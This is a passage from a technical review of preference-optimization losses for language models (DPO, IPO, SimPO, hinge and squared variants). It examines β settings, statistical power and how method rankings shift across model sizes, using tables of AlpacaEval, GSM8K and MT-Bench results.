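Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity. Responses to some prompts score higher on average than responses to others, and a pointwise loss uses capacity to change each prompt's average, which doesn't affect a pairwise loss. They expect this to matter only for tasks of intermediate difficulty, since an easy task leaves capacity to spare and a very hard one leaves too little for either method. This explanation fits their results, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

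In the first version of the paper, Gorbatovski and colleagues prove that as β approaches zero, the gradients of APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO point in the same direction as DPO's. This makes the gap more puzzling, because the best β for the 8-billion-parameter model was only 0.003 for both DPO and APO-Zero. At that β, the two losses weight pairs differently only if a response's log-probability changes by hundreds. Either changes that large occurred during training, or the gap has some other cause.

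The small values of β may also explain why the logistic and squared losses gave such similar results, since the shape of a loss matters little while margins are small. For the original form of IPO, the best β was 0.001, which puts the target at ρ = 500. At ρ = 50, the squared loss still has 90% of its starting weight, and the logistic loss at β = 0.003 has 93%.

A fair search has to vary β and the learning rate together and measure more than the training loss. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) compares two DPO runs on Qwen3-4B, one with twice the β and half the learning rate of the other. Their loss curves were nearly identical, but their KL divergences from the reference model differed substantially.

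### Hinge losses on a half-billion-parameter model

In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025) tested whether hinge losses suit small models. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for three passes with β = 0.1 and used GPT-4 Turbo to compare its answers to 805 prompts with those of Davinci-003.

| Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
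|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.9% | 16.4% |
| DPO | 34.4% | 15.0% |
| DPO with a hinge | 34.6% | 16.4% |
| APO-Zero | 34.0% | 15.7% |
| APO-Zero with a hinge | 36.0% | 17.1% |

The largest gain from a hinge was 2.0 points, which is smaller than the standard error of such a difference, about 2.4 points. DPO with a hinge was no better than the starting model after the length correction.

Yao and colleagues attribute the gains to hard-example mining. They argue that the hinge drops easy pairs, many of which favour the longer answer, so training concentrates on the rest. But they also report that with β = 0.1, the small model rarely reached the hinge's threshold. Most pairs therefore kept a constant weight throughout training, and the hinge had little chance to drop the easy ones. With β at 1 or more, they found that too many pairs dropped out early and learning stalled. Their formula for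 APO-Zero with a hinge, as printed, also applies β twice, which at β = 0.1 would put the threshold at a log-probability change of 100 instead of 10.

### Twenty methods scored on mathematics

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested versions of Qwen 2.5 Instruct on the 1,319 mathematics problems of GSM8K, which can be scored without a judge. The preference pairs came from models' own answers to the training problems. Li used default settings for each method, including β = 0.1 for DPO and IPO, without tuning them individually.

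Li compared DPO with 19 other methods at 1.5 billion parameters, using five seeds for each. DPO averaged 49.8%. The hinge loss scored 0.1 points higher, label smoothing 1.0 higher and IPO 2.6 higher. After correction for the 19 comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. Li concludes that the choice of loss changes the score by about 1 point and recommends plain DPO.

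The test was too weak to support such a firm conclusion. DPO's score varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With five runs per method and the correction for multiple comparisons, a true difference would have to be 7 or 8 points to have an 80% chance of being significant. Li puts the required difference at 1 point.

Li later found that a fault in the data loader had kept the training data in the same order for every seed, and repeated five of the methods with the fault fixed. Over three seeds, IPO, which uses the squared loss, averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6. IPO's lead is clear at these settings, although tuning could change it.

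SimPO probably did poorly because of its settings. It compares average log-probabilities per token, with a target margin of γ/β in favor of the preferred response. Li used γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, which gives a margin of 5. To meet it, the preferred response's tokens must be about 150 times as probable, on average, as the rejected response's. Gorbatovski and colleagues used the ratio that SimPO's creators recommend, 0.5, which requires a factor of only 1.6.

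### Whether rankings hold from small models to large ones

The ranking of losses on a small model is a poor guide to their ranking on a larger one. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the pairwise methods' average lead on AlpacaEval 2 was 0.5 points at 3 billion parameters and 5.1 points at 8 billion. The rank correlation between the two sizes was only 0.43 across all eight methods. On the smaller model, all eight scored within 1.1 points of one another, so their order was mostly noise.

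Li reports a larger change, with SimPO going from worst on small models to best at 7 billion parameters. The last column of the table uses a looser rule for finding the final answer in a response.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 7B, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
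| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

At 7 billion parameters, SimPO ranks first under the strict rule, which also rewards correct formatting, but falls behind both DPO and IPO under the looser rule. Formatting affected the 3-billion-parameter model's results even more. Before any preference tuning, that model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the looser one.

The ranking of DPO and IPO also changes with model size under both rules. However, sampling error could account for DPO's 2.5-point lead at 7 billion parameters. The largest model was also trained with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, while the others in the table had all their parameters trained. At 3 billion parameters, LoRA made little difference to the scores.

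The next table collects comparisons of loss curves. AlpacaEval figures are differences in length-controlled win rate, and GSM8K figures are differences in accuracy, all in points.

| Study | Model | Test | Tuned for each loss | Hinge minus logistic | Squared minus logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | AlpacaEval 1 | No | +1.4 | – |
| Li | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | GSM8K | No | – | +0.5 |
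| Li | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | GSM8K | No | +0.1 | +3.2 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2 | Yes | – | −0.2 |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma, 7B | AlpacaEval 2 | No | +0.4 | – |
| Li | Qwen 2.5, 7B | GSM8K | No | – | −2.5 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | Yes | – | +1.4 |

The differences show no trend with size. The two largest, in opposite directions, both come from models with untuned settings.

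Rankings also change between models of similar size. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applied six methods to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, using LoRA and UltraFeedback. GPT-5.4-mini scored the resulting models on MT-Bench.

| Model | Starting model | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.59 | 4.70 |
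| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.62 | 2.12 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.33 | 5.41 |

DPO and SimPO stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model each time, and which of the two scored higher depended on the model. ORPO's score fell sharply on Llama, although ORPO had the highest AlpacaEval 2 score in the tuned comparison on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. ORPO's training settings are a likely reason for the drop.

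Some losses are also harder to tune than others. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) reports that, with Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, several DPO variants gave no consistent gain over SimPO and were often more sensitive to their settings. The best β also changes with model size, so a comparison across sizes needs a separate search for β at each size. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) does this for models from 135 million to 8 billion parameters. The largest model in these comparisons has 14 billion parameters, so they provide no direct evidence about much larger models.
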